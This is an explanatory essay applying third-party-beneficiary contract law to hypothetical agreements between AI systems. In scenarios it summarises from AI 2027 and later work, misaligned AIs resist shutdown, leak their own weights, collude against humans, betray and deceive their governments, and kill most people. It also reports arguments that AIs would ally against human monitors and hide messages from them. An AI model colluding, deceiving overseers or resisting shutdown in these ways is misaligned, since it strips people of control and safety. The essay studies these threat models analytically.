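# Humans as third-party beneficiaries of agreements among AI systems

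## How AI systems might make agreements that concern humans

A third-party beneficiary is someone outside an agreement who gains if the parties keep it. With life insurance, for example, an insurer and a parent make the contract, and the children get the money. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect that powerful AI systems will one day settle their conflicts with each other by agreement, when humans are too weak to take part in the negotiation. Any protection humans then had would depend on promises that AI systems had made to one another. Similar promises exist in contract law and diplomacy. Courts have to decide when an outsider may enforce a contract between other people. Under the minority treaties of 1919 to 1939, certain states promised other states that they would treat their racial, linguistic and religious minorities well, but gave those minorities no legal power to enforce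 the promise.

An AI agreement is a settlement between AI systems that pursue goals of their own. An assistant that negotiates a supply contract on a company's instructions does not make one, because the company is the party to the contract. Suppose instead that two AI systems, A and B, agree to divide up the solar system. In one term, the Earth clause, each promises the other to leave the Earth and human property alone, so if A violates the clause, it breaks a promise to B. No human negotiated the clause, and perhaps no human knows of it.

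No agreement of this kind is on record. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents had coordinated with one another without permission, but that was not a binding agreement. The reasons to expect one are theoretical, and most concern what the parties would lose by fighting.

### Why AI systems might settle rather than fight

Suppose A and B both want resources worth $20 trillion. Both know that A would win a war with probability 0.9, and that the war would cost each side $1 trillion. Fighting is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 1 = $17 trillion to A and 0.1 × 20 − 1 = $1 trillion to B. Because avoiding war saves $2 trillion in total, any split that gives A more than $17 trillion and less than $19 trillion leaves both better off than fighting.

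Two obstacles can keep them from reaching that split. One is bargaining, because each side wants the better end of the range and they may disagree about the odds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* explains why bargaining failures might persist even among superintelligent systems that faithfully serve their developers.

The other obstacle is enforcement. Suppose A has a 0.9 chance of winning a fight with B, and they agree to roll a ten-sided die instead, with A taking everything on nine of the ten faces. If A loses the roll and nothing forces it to honor the agreement, it can attack anyway. B's chance of losing everything then rises from 0.9 to 0.99, so B does better to refuse the die and fight at the start. Without enforcement, paying B to surrender also fails, because A can take the payment back once it has won.

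People expect AI systems to do better than humans mainly at enforcing agreements. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, considered two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and contract enforcement, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers and staff working for the owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AI systems, because two of them could create a third AI to act for both.

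*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, describes how two AI systems might make an agreement. They first design a new superintelligence together, building it either to pursue a compromise between their interests or to obey a treaty, and then let it replace them both. The AI Futures Project, which produced the forecast, considers the first step impossible today but easy once somebody has worked out how to give a superintelligence chosen goals, because anyone who can align a system to a written specification can align it to a treaty.

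The replacement works without either side having to trust the other's goodwill. If one side cheats when the new system already runs on 30% of each side's computers, the cheater has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure, which obeys the treaty, as well as all of its opponent's. Either side could hide a few data centres full of treaty-breaking AI, but once the new system runs most of that side's machines, it will use them to search for the hidden ones.

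When the successor system runs on only 2% of the machines, it deters hardly anyone, so the parties still need ordinary inspection at first. They also need to know that the successor really wants what its design documents say it wants. *AI 2027* assumes that they will know this, but there are reasons to doubt it. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* points out that AI systems may have no explicit statement of their goals to merge, and compares reading another system's source code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. Software can also copy itself and disappear, so an AI system that cheats is harder to punish than a person. The scheme therefore depends on a science of reading AI minds, which may arrive late or favour one side. If it does arrive, the parties will have a stronger guarantee than any two human governments have been able to give each other.

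### Whether humans would share in the peace

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that humans could live under a peace that AI systems keep among themselves. In October 2009 he attended a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson (2009) replied that they had missed the big picture. He compared the problem to choosing a new country, where people ask whether they could prosper and whether anybody keeps theft and violence in check, rather than how the inhabitants answer values surveys. Hanson argues that while robots are not vastly more capable than humans, humans should want them to be capable, law-abiding partners. Later the choice is more like picking a country to retire to, because a retiree has few skills to sell and mostly needs the locals to respect property.

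Hanson made this hope conditional on the robots using the same law to keep the peace with humans as they use among themselves. If they do, human "retirement income" should be enough for people to live comfortably and watch a world that no longer centers on them.

When readers asked why the robots would not simply exterminate the retirees, Hanson responded in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. Any majority could in principle gang up on a small group and take what it has, he argued, but people today don't do this to the old or the idle rich because coordinating such an attack is hard, and the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. The first attack would also make the next one easier, so every remaining group would have to fear being next. A group with many ties to the rest of society would hear of the plan early, retaliate against the planners and propose other victims. *Chalmers Reply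 #2*, Hanson's later response to the philosopher David Chalmers, argues that strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts is the most robust way to soften conflict with superintelligence.

Much of this depends on who counts as part of society. In 2009 Hanson, quoting his 1994 essay, wrote that violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture, and he listed wars between neighbours, ethnic revolts and slave risings. He concluded that humans should let digital minds live, work and trade among them. But if AI systems end up dealing mostly with each other, they will be separated from humans much like the groups in his examples, which would then be evidence against his view.

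*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* raises a further worry. Law protects the weak as long as most of the power in a society stays committed to enforcing it, as it does today. That stability should carry over to AI systems if it comes from something general about institutions or about agents with goals, but it may not if it comes from human traits such as empathy or conformism.

Dai disputes an earlier step in the argument, saying that if AI systems can merge, they will not need law to keep the peace among themselves, much less the same law that humans use. Humans would then have no shared law to protect them, and work to preserve legal institutions into the AI era would likely be futile.

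Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, answered Hanson with a historical example in a comment on Dai's post. European states fought each other constantly, yet divided up Africa, Asia and the Americas among themselves more or less peacefully. Kokotajlo imagined a follower of Hanson in a Native American tribe who advises his people to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the same balance of power that protects the Europeans from one another. Kokotajlo wrote that this adviser "would have been disastrously wrong." AI systems might likewise compete fiercely, or even fight, and still cut humans out of any deal they reach.

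Hanson can reply that his condition failed here, because the colonial powers never applied the same law to the peoples they conquered. That is true, but the example also damages his point about fear. Short people who help to kill tall people may worry that blond people will be next, but two empires dividing a third people's land need not have that worry if each sees itself as a different kind of thing from the victim. AI systems could easily see themselves as different from humans in the same way.

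The two men seem to have exchanged views on this in 2022. Hanson (2022), in *Why not wait on AI risk?*, remarked that nobody in the debate appeared to have engaged with him for years, and Kokotajlo repeated the colonial argument in the discussion that followed, *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*. He added that all but one of the AI systems might join with humans to defeat the remaining one. The winners would then face the same choice again, and because AI systems keep gaining power relative to humans, the humans would eventually become more of a liability than an asset to their own side. He also cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who holds that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

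Someone replying in that thread, apparently Hanson, agreed that AI systems would become powerful but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. Kokotajlo had compared humans to horses, and the commenter objected that horses never built humans or raised them in a horse society where each human served a particular horse.

Kokotajlo replied with a parable. An island called Atlantis, surrounded by cliffs that no army can climb, admits European workers from 1500 onwards on its own terms. Its religion forbids Atlanteans from learning foreign languages or understanding foreign ideas, though they may use foreign tools. The ban represents humans' inability to keep up with AI. By 1800 the newcomers outnumber the natives a hundred to one and run the whole economy. They arrived gradually, as servants, and have all the ties to local society that Hanson would want. Kokotajlo finds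 it wildly implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in charge.

The parable shows that integration can fail to protect a people who fall steadily further behind, but not that the newcomers would rather kill the Atlanteans than pay them pensions. Neither man has much evidence on that question beyond the historical cases he chose.

Thane Ruthenis considers a safety proposal for developers who cannot give AI systems the right goals. They might run several systems at once and reward each one for informing on the others, on the theory that systems at odds with humanity are also at odds with each other. Ruthenis expects the systems to ally against humans anyway. He argues that excellent reasoners converge on similar ways of reasoning, so each can predict the others well enough for all of them to settle on the same bargain without communicating. Systems that can specify their own goals exactly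 can build a joint successor that pursues a weighted sum of those goals. Humans in this situation have already failed to specify their own goals, so they can't add them to the sum or check the result. If the systems can communicate, they can also hide messages that only another superintelligence would notice.

He thinks the conclusion holds without any of that. An example is a tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations both want. A clever member of the tribe offers each nation help against the other. The offer is good, and one nation takes it home to consider. But the two nations' envoys meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe, and they understand each other far better. In those meetings they bargain with the offer. One side hints at it to win a small point, the other begins to suspect a trap, and the offer loses value. In the end the rival makes a counter-offer that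 the tribe could not have matched even if it had been in the room.

This last argument is the most persuasive because it requires little more than that AI systems talk to each other faster and with better understanding than they talk to people. It does also assume that none of them cares about humans or speaks for them. But the argument concerns who takes part in the negotiation, and parties can exclude someone from a negotiation and still have their own reasons to include a term that benefits that person. Ruthenis therefore gives strong grounds for thinking that humans would not be a party to an AI agreement, but much weaker grounds for thinking that the agreement would contain nothing like the Earth clause.

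### Two fictional settlements

The AI Futures Project has published two fictional stories in which AI systems make such an agreement. The group compares writing about systems more capable than any human to guessing the chess moves of a much better player, and it includes the details to make the stories concrete.

In *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain builds Agent-4, a system whose goals have drifted from those its developers intended. In the version of the story known as the race ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 after evidence of this comes out. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By 2028 most of the American government trusts Agent-5. Only DeepCent-2, the leading Chinese system, understands what is happening, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. The two systems have different goals, but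 they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Each then persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries put factories, robots and arms under AI control.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the American and Chinese governments make peace in 2029 on terms that their AI systems propose. The two systems together design a single successor, Consensus-1, that will replace them both. Under the agreement, it will be programmed to want America, China, and everyone else to flourish. Under international monitoring, America ceremoniously replaces the chips that run Agent-5, and China does the same for its own system. The public terms are a sham, but the deal is a real compromise between the two misaligned systems, which did not want to fight each other. Consensus-1 serves the two systems that designed it and, through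 Agent-5, also serves Agent-4.

For a while humans live extremely well, with cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income. Early in 2030 the robot economy runs out of room. Consensus-1 builds around the humans for about three months, then decides they are too much of an obstacle and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

The public text of that deal named humans as the beneficiaries, but the outcome depended on the goals inside Consensus-1, which no human could read. The AI systems could have spared the planet while giving up little. In a note to the story, the AI Futures Project remarks that if the Earth were special to Agent-4, Consensus-1 could preserve it and take material from Mercury and the asteroids instead, but the two systems' compromise included no such term.

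The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two of the assumptions. OpenBrain now has two close American rivals, and Agent-4 resists when the government orders its shutdown. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, allies itself with the Chinese system that becomes Deep-2, and later leaks its own weights, the files that allow anyone with enough computers to run it. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, begin to use it. By then the best American system is Elaris Labs' Elara-3, which really does serve its developers.

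In December 2027, after an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre, Agent-4 and Deep-2 judge that a takeover would probably fail and contact Elara-3 directly. They threaten war with conventional and biological weapons, and propose a settlement. They care little for the Earth and offer to leave it to Elara-3 if it splits the rest of the universe with them. Elara-3's side would probably win a war, but Elara-3 cares about the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything. The three systems agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space, Agent-4 will get 25%, and Elara-3 will hold the other 25% in service of the United States and its allies.

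A new system, Consensus-1, will enforce both this division and a public arms control treaty between states. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and factories need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. In the meantime, governments shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining processors so that nobody can train a stronger system. The AI systems are only fairly certain that they have built the division of space into Consensus-1's goals.

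Elara-3 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments about the arms treaty but leave out the division of space. In this version the deal holds. The AI systems leave for the stars, and humanity permanently loses three quarters of the universe. The United States and its allies overthrow the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian governments, which learn too late that their own advisers had betrayed them. The scenario's author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it upheld the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, and he could not tell whether that reflected something about the world or his own lack of imagination. The story is weak evidence that AI systems would settle in this way, but it does show how one agreement can treat different groups of humans very differently.

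The offer to leave the Earth alone is similar to the Earth clause, except that Elara-3 bargained for the Americans, told them the terms and kept a quarter of space for them. Nobody in that negotiation acted for the people of Brazil or China, and nobody acts for any human in the negotiation between A and B.

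## What separates a party, a beneficiary and a bystander

Two sisters inherit a farm and agree to divide it. Anna negotiates for herself. Ruth lives abroad, so she sends a lawyer to negotiate and sign for her. The sisters agree that their uncle may stay in the cottage rent-free for the rest of his life. Because Anna wants the timber later, they also agree to leave a wood standing, which pleases a neighbour who likes the view.

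Anna and Ruth are the parties. Their consent makes the agreement, which binds them both. Ruth is a party even though she never attended a meeting, because the lawyer acted on her authority. In legal terms, Ruth is the principal and the lawyer is her agent. The agent's signature creates rights and duties for the principal but not for the agent. The uncle is an intended beneficiary, an outsider to whom the sisters meant to give a right to performance. The neighbour is an incidental beneficiary, because he gains only if Anna's plans happen to suit him. The land is subject matter. The sisters dispose of it, and nobody thinks it has a claim against them.

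People can also be the subject matter of an agreement. When the European empires divided Africa among themselves, they divided its inhabitants along with the land. Daniel Kokotajlo used this division as part of his example against Hanson.

Whether a person is a party, a beneficiary or a bystander does not depend on how much they gain. The neighbour may care more about the wood than the uncle cares about the cottage, but still has no right to enforce the agreement.

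### How outsiders came to be able to sue

For a long time, English law would not have let the uncle enforce the contract either. Under the rule of privity, only a party could sue on a contract. The Lord Chancellor's Department's explanatory notes to the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* state that this applied even if the whole purpose of the contract was to benefit an outsider.

The standard example is *Tweddle v Atkinson*, decided by the Queen's Bench in June 1861. The fathers of a bride and groom agreed to pay the groom a sum of money. The bride's father died without paying, and the groom sued the executor. According to PastPaperHero's student guide, *Tweddle v Atkinson (1861) 1 B & S 393*, the fathers had agreed that the groom could sue, but he still lost. *Privity of Contract* quotes Mr Justice Wightman's reason, that "no stranger to the consideration can take advantage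 of a contract". Consideration is what someone gives or does in return for a promise, and the groom had given nothing. *Tweddle v Atkinson, Executor of Guy, Deceased* summarises Mr Justice Crompton as holding that consideration has to come from the promisee, the person who receives the promise.

Humans would fail on both counts under the Earth clause, because A makes its promise to B and humans give A nothing in return. A sentence in the agreement allowing humans to sue would not have helped them in 1861, since the groom's agreement had a sentence allowing him to sue and he still lost.

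Other European legal systems developed their own rules for promises that benefit third parties. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Contract in Favour of a Third Party* (2012) lists the French *stipulation pour autrui*, provisions in the German civil code of 1900, and the Scots *jus quaesitum tertio*, a right that a third party acquires.

New York broke with the English rule about eighteen months before *Tweddle*. The Historical Society of the New York Courts sets out the facts in *Lawrence v. Fox, 1859*. A man named Holly lent Fox $300. Holly told Fox that he owed Lawrence the same amount and had agreed to repay it the next day, and Fox promised to pay Lawrence for him. Fox never paid, so Lawrence sued, and a jury in Buffalo awarded him $344.66 with interest.

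Fox appealed, arguing among other things that he had promised Lawrence nothing. Judge Gray of the New York Court of Appeals upheld the award in *Lawrence v Fox*. He reasoned that when one person makes a promise to another for a third person's benefit, the third person can sue if the promisor breaks it. He traced this principle to an 1806 New York decision. He added that if the technical rules required a different result, a court should not strain to apply them "in the face of manifest justice".

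Judge Comstock dissented, writing that Lawrence had "nothing to do with the promise". Holly and Fox had made the arrangement and could change it, for example by agreeing that Fox would repay Holly instead. (Modern law limits that power once a beneficiary's right has vested.) Comstock accepted that Lawrence could have sued if Holly had given Fox money to hold in trust for him, because Lawrence would then have had an interest in the money itself. But Fox had borrowed the money and could spend it as he liked.

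Only four of the eight judges clearly accepted Gray's reasoning. Two dissented, and two others, Johnson and Denio, agreed with the result but treated Holly as Lawrence's agent. Lawrence had not known about the deal, but he could ratify it, meaning approve it, when he found out. On that view Lawrence was a party, so the court did not need a new rule about outsiders.

Holly's debt to Lawrence came from gambling, according to *Third-Party Beneficiaries of Government Contracts*, a note in the Michigan Law Review that draws on the work of Anthony Jon Waters. New York courts would not enforce gambling debts, so Lawrence had no legal claim against Holly, but Fox's promise gave him one against Fox. The lack of an earlier legal claim on B would therefore not rule out a human claim under the Earth clause.

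### The modern tests

American courts now often use section 302 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. A Restatement is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and it has no force until a court adopts it. Prince (1984), in *Perfecting the Third Party Beneficiary Standing Rule Under Section 302*, gives the full text. An outsider has to meet two requirements to be an intended beneficiary:

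1. Recognising the outsider's right to performance must be appropriate to carry out the intention of the parties.
2. Either performance will satisfy the promisee's obligation to pay the outsider money, as in *Lawrence*, or the circumstances indicate that the promisee intends to give the outsider the benefit of the performance.

Everybody else who gains is an incidental beneficiary. The parties can also agree that someone who would otherwise qualify does not.

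If A promises B to leave the Earth alone, B is the promisee, so a court would ask whether B wanted humans to benefit. It would then have to decide whether giving humans a right to performance fits what A and B both intended. The second requirement may be harder to satisfy, because two powerful systems could agree that humans should be safe without wanting humans to be able to enforce the agreement.

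Intention is hard to establish even when the parties are ordinary people and companies. Prince notes that Arthur Corbin and Samuel Williston, who wrote the two classic American treatises on contracts, both singled out this area of law as inconsistent and uncertain. Some of the cases Prince discusses involve people who, like humans in the Earth clause, had no part in the negotiation. Vietnamese refugees sued a relief agency over its resettlement agreement with the American government and lost, because the court found no sign that anyone had meant to give individual refugees rights. But a court held that American air passengers and their heirs were beneficiaries of an international agreement on what airlines owe after a crash. In Oregon, a foster child claimed that the state had promised to find him an adoptive home in return for his parents giving up their rights, and the state supreme court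 allowed the claim to proceed.

The UK Parliament changed Britain's rule with the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*. Section 1 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly gives the outsider that right, so the groom in *Tweddle* would now win. An outsider can also enforce a term that purports to benefit them, unless the contract, properly read, shows that the parties did not intend the outsider to enforce it. If the contract is silent about enforcement, the presumption therefore favors the outsider.

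The contract also has to identify the outsider expressly, by name, as a member of a class or by description. If A and B agree only that neither will alter the Earth, they have identified no human being. If they agree to leave "human property" alone, humans can argue that the clause identifies them as a class, the property's owners. A and B could remove the doubt by writing "for the benefit of all humans, born and unborn".

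A third party need not exist when the contract is made, so people who are not yet born can be beneficiaries. The Lord Chancellor's Department gives the examples of an unborn child, a future spouse and a company not yet incorporated. This rule would cover most of the people protected by a clause meant to last for centuries, because they would be born after the contract was made.

A and B could defeat every human claim under the Act with one sentence stating that no third party may enforce the agreement. English commercial contracts often contain such a sentence. A and B could also let humans enforce the agreement only on certain conditions, such as going to arbitration instead of court.

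An outsider who can enforce a term is still not a party for every purpose. Another British statute, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, restricts how far one side can use its written standard terms to escape liability for breach, but that protection applies between contracting parties, and the 1999 Act does not extend it to outsiders. A beneficiary can therefore enforce the promise only as the parties wrote it, and has less power than a party to object that the terms are unfair.

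### The promisee's claim and the promisor's defences

A promisee can enforce a promise made for someone else's benefit, even where that person cannot. *Beswick v. Beswick*, decided by the House of Lords in 1967, concerned an elderly coal merchant, Peter Beswick, who had transferred his business to his nephew. In return, the nephew promised to pay him £6 10s a week for life, and then £5 a week to his widow. After Beswick died, the nephew made one payment to the widow and stopped.

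The widow was not a party to the contract, and this was decades before the 1999 Act. But as administrator of her husband's estate, she could bring the claim he would have had as promisee. The nephew's breach had cost the estate nothing, since the money was due to her personally, so ordinary compensation might have been worth very little. The House of Lords therefore ordered specific performance, requiring the nephew to pay the annuity as promised. The 1999 Act preserves the promisee's right to sue alongside the outsider's.

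B would be in the estate's position. If A strips the Earth for metal, B may lose nothing, so a rule that A must compensate B for its losses would protect nobody. B would need to insist that A perform the agreement. Mrs Beswick controlled the estate's claim and wanted the money, but humans would not control B, and B might not want to quarrel with A on their behalf.

The outsider's right also has the weaknesses of the contract it comes from. As Prince explains, a third party cannot enforce a contract that the promisee could not enforce, a principle now in section 309 of the Restatement. Section 3 of the British Act has a similar rule. The Lord Chancellor's Department gives the example of a buyer who agrees to pay the price of goods to a third party. If the seller delivers substandard goods, the buyer can reduce or refuse the payment, even though the third party had nothing to do with the goods.

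Suppose A promised to leave the Earth alone in exchange for B's promise to stay off the moons of Jupiter, and B then starts mining one of them. If the breach would excuse A from keeping its promise to B, A can use the same excuse against humans, even if they did nothing wrong and could not have stopped B. A could also raise its own complaints against humans. In the department's example, a promisor owes a third party £1,000 but has to pay only £400 because the third party owes the promisor £600. Similarly, if humans sabotaged A's factories, A could deduct the loss from any money it owed the saboteurs.

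The parties can agree to give up these defences. In another of the department's examples, a buyer who owes the seller for earlier purchases buys a painting for a third party, and the contract bars the seller from withholding the painting because of those debts. A similar sentence in the Earth clause could make the promise to spare the Earth independent of the rest of the agreement. This would remove one of the easiest ways for humans to lose their protection through somebody else's breach.

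### Humanity as "the public"

A promise that benefits eight billion people is more like a government contract than like a promise to pay one man's debt. American courts are usually reluctant to let members of the public enforce government contracts, and the leading case arose from a fire.

A city in New York had a contract with a water company to keep its hydrants at a certain pressure. A warehouse burned down, and the owner sued the company, claiming that proper pressure would have let firefighters stop the fire before it reached his building. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo's court dismissed the claim. As *Third-Party Beneficiaries of Government Contracts* recounts, Cardozo accepted that nearly every sensible city contract is for the public's benefit, so he also required that the parties had meant the company to be liable to individual members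 of the public as well as to the city. Otherwise the company would face an overwhelming risk in return for modest pay. He gave the example of a visitor who catches cold in an unheated public building and sues the firm that had agreed to heat it.

Section 313 of the Restatement keeps this caution in the modern rules. Its text mainly restricts claims for consequential damages, which are losses that follow from a failure of service, such as the burned warehouse. But courts often treat it as a general presumption that members of the public are incidental beneficiaries.

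In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a county could not sue as a third-party beneficiary, even though it belonged to a group that Congress had plainly wanted to help. Drug companies that take part in Medicaid must sign a standard agreement with the federal government that caps the prices they charge certain hospitals and clinics, many of which serve the poor. The county, which ran some of these facilities, accused several manufacturers of overcharging. The Court reasoned that the agreements repeated obligations that Congress had set by statute, and that Congress had left enforcement to a federal department. Letting the county sue on the agreements would in effect have let it enforce a statute that gave it no right to sue.

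The Michigan note argues for a looser rule. It begins with a 1934 case that third parties won. Ford built a tunnel to bring water to its River Rouge plant, and promised the city of Detroit that it would pay for any damage to private property. Construction badly damaged a building, and the Michigan Supreme Court let the owners enforce the promise, although they had no contract with Ford. According to the note, they would probably lose today.

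It mainly argues that the fear of unlimited liability is not specific to governments. If a vendor delivers a part late to a manufacturer, a long chain of shops could lose sales, but contract law already stops most of them from suing the vendor, with no separate rule about public bodies. Governments are also unreliable promisees. A city may obtain a promise for a poor neighbourhood because it needs political support for a project, then decline to enforce the promise because the company has powerful friends. Contractors who expect this can bid too low and then break their promises. The present rule is also unpredictable. In 2010, two federal courts read the same agreement between the mortgage company Fannie Mae and its loan servicers, and one found a clear intent to benefit eligible borrowers while the other found that the language ruled it out.

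The note proposes that courts consider who benefits from performance, whether the injured people have any other remedy, and what form of damages they want. The question about benefit comes from Williston, who thought the case for letting an outsider sue was strongest when the promisee had no financial interest in performance. Nobody else then has much reason to enforce the promise.

Humans would have a strong case on these tests. B may have nothing to gain from the Earth's survival, and humans would have no other remedy. They would mostly want A to stay away, so A would face far less liability than it would from billions of claims for money. *Astra* is also a poor fit, because no legislature backs an AI agreement and no department is responsible for enforcing it. But the looser rule is still a proposal, and a court following the current one would probably start by presuming that humans are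 incidental beneficiaries. A and B could most reliably overcome that presumption by stating in the agreement that humans may enforce the clause.

### Different reasons for sparing the Earth

A and B could leave the Earth alone for several reasons, and the reason affects where humans stand.

If neither system wants the Earth, their agreement may not mention it. Humans are then bystanders with no promise to enforce, however well things turn out for them. A and B might instead put the Earth off limits so that neither can use it as a base against the other. Humans would then be incidental beneficiaries, like people living in a buffer zone, because they would benefit from a term that neither system asked for on their account.

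Perhaps A would happily mine the Earth, but B would take offence. B's reason matters, and one way to test it is to ask whether B would still insist on the clause if every human had moved to another planet. If so, B cares about the Earth, and humans only happen to benefit. If not, B was trying to protect humans, which is much closer to section 302. Even then, B might think of humans as an owner thinks of a dog left at a kennel. The owner wants the dog to be happy and will complain if the staff neglect it, but doesn't mean to give the dog a right against the kennel.

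The case is more awkward if A cares about humans and B does not. In the Earth clause, each system makes a promise to the other. Under Section 302, humans' status depends on whom the promisee wants to benefit. A wants humans to benefit from B's promise, so they may be intended beneficiaries of it. B has no such wish about A's promise and may have demanded it only because A demanded the same from B, so humans may be only incidental beneficiaries of that one. This may be less bad than it sounds, because the promise humans could enforce binds B, the system more likely to harm them. The British Act would treat the two promises more equally, since humans' status under it depends on what each term purports to do for them, whichever party wanted it.

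Finally, A may be bound to obey humans. If people told A to negotiate and A acted on their authority, they are principals and therefore parties. But suppose that A's developers built in a duty to protect humans, and years later A obtained B's promise to fulfil that duty without any human instructing it to or authorising the bargain. The first Restatement, from 1932, might have covered those humans as creditor beneficiaries. As Prince quotes it, an outsider qualified if performance would satisfy an "actual or supposed or asserted duty" of the promisee. Section 302 narrowed that route to obligations to pay money, so humans would now have to show that A intended them to have the benefit, which should not be difficult if A was built to protect them.

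### Agents and the people they act for

When a traveller tells an AI assistant to book a flight, the contract is between the traveller and the airline. The assistant is not a party because it has no legal personality, owns no money and cannot be sued, and it uses the traveller's authority and payment card. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, provides that two programs can form a contract between the people using them even if nobody has looked at the terms. The traveller is not a third-party beneficiary either, because there is no contract between the airline and the assistant from which the traveller could benefit.

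A party has obligations as well as rights. The traveller can demand the seat but has to pay for it, and may be stuck with a non-refundable ticket if the assistant chose badly within its instructions. A beneficiary can receive a right without owing anything. Similarly, if A negotiated with B as humanity's agent, humans might have to give up Mars in return for the Earth, and B could hold them to it. If A negotiated only for itself and obtained the Earth clause as a favour to humans, they would have promised nothing but would have had no say in the terms.

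Humans could not simply adopt a favourable deal later by ratifying it, in the way Johnson and Denio thought Lawrence had. Ratification ordinarily requires that the agent claimed to be acting for somebody else, and A and B make no such claim because each is bargaining for itself.

The same AI system can also be an agent in one agreement and a party in its own right in another, as in the fictional settlements that produce Consensus-1. The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario includes a public arms control treaty between states and a secret division of space between AI systems. Different groups of humans have different positions in each agreement.

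| People | Public arms treaty | Secret division of space |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Party | Party, with Elara-3 as its agent |
| Its closest allies | Parties if they signed, otherwise incidental beneficiaries | Intended beneficiaries |
| Other countries using American AI | Parties if they signed, otherwise incidental beneficiaries | Intended beneficiaries only if they count as "allies" |
| China | Party | Subject matter |
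| Countries hosting Agent-4, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan | Parties if they signed, otherwise incidental beneficiaries | Subject matter |

The United States is a party to the secret deal because Elara-3 bargained on its behalf and reported the whole discussion, and the White House decided to go ahead. The deal is also meant to benefit America's closest allies (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Israel), because Elara-3 holds a quarter of space in service of the United States and its allies. But the Americans keep the deal secret from everyone outside the highest levels of their own government. This is odd, because the allies had been given votes on any decision that might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. They may have had a right to be parties, but they ended up as beneficiaries without knowing it.

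A larger group of countries accepted a share of American computing power and let American inspectors into their data centres. Nobody consulted them, and any claim they have to that quarter of space depends on what "allies" means.

China signed the public treaty, but Deep-2 made the secret deal on its own behalf. Deep-2 and Agent-4 agreed to let Elara-3 do as it liked with the Earth, including the people of China, Russia and Brazil. Those people got some benefits, including peace, a basic income and fusion power, but Deep-2 and Agent-4 asked for nothing on their behalf.

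In the race ending of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the American and Chinese governments are parties to the public agreement, and everyone else is an intended beneficiary on paper. In the real compromise between the two AI systems, every human is subject matter. Agent-5's principal, loosely speaking, is Agent-4 rather than the United States.

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the two nations again have different roles. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and eventually builds Safer-4, which serves its American developers. DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, secretly tells Safer-4 that it does not care about China and asks what Safer-4 will offer. Under their deal, Safer-4 gets most of space and can do more or less what it wants on Earth. DeepCent-2 will even let it replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state in return for an extra few percent of the resources. Safer-4 reports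 all this to the White House, so the United States is again a party. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a decoy peace treaty. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the government's attempts to suppress protests, and the government falls in a bloodless coup.

Under ordinary agency law, when an agent betrays its principal and the other side knows it, the principal can usually have the resulting contract set aside. Beijing would have a strong case against the decoy treaty, but it would need to know what had happened and find a court that could make Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 obey.

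## Why AI systems would promise anything to humans who can offer nothing in return

A union can win higher wages because it can stop the work, and a firm can charge more for a part that nobody else makes. Suppose humans have no such hold over A and B. The Earth clause then cannot be a price that A and B pay to humans, so at least one of the two systems must want it for reasons of its own. In steps, the argument runs:

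1. The terms of an agreement reflect what each party can offer the others or withhold from them.
2. Humans can offer A and B nothing they want, and can withhold nothing they need.
3. So any term that benefits humans is there because it serves the aims of A or B.

The first premise is about how much a party can get, and leaves open what it asks for. A sought-after footballer can insist that his new club also hire his brother. The brother has nothing to bargain with, and the club will probably pay the player a little less because of him.

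A weak bargaining position can leave humans worse off than they were before AI, as well as depriving them of a share of the gains. In bargaining theory, a party's disagreement point is what it would have if talks failed. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which may be less than it had before the two sides met. Humans now own nearly everything on Earth. If A and B could take it all whenever they liked, humans would be better off with a deal that left them a tenth of it than with no deal, but still far worse off than in a world without AI.

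Power that humans hold before the talks begin can also matter. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes AI systems that commit themselves in advance, such as by resolving never to accept less than half. A's developers might have built in a similar commitment to human safety while they could still switch A off. The Earth clause would then exist because of power that humans had since lost. The conclusion still holds, because by the time A meets B, the commitment is one of A's own aims.

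### Whether humans would have anything to trade

The second premise is easier to doubt. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans could have things to sell to AI systems for a long time, and that this trade could prevent conflict between them.

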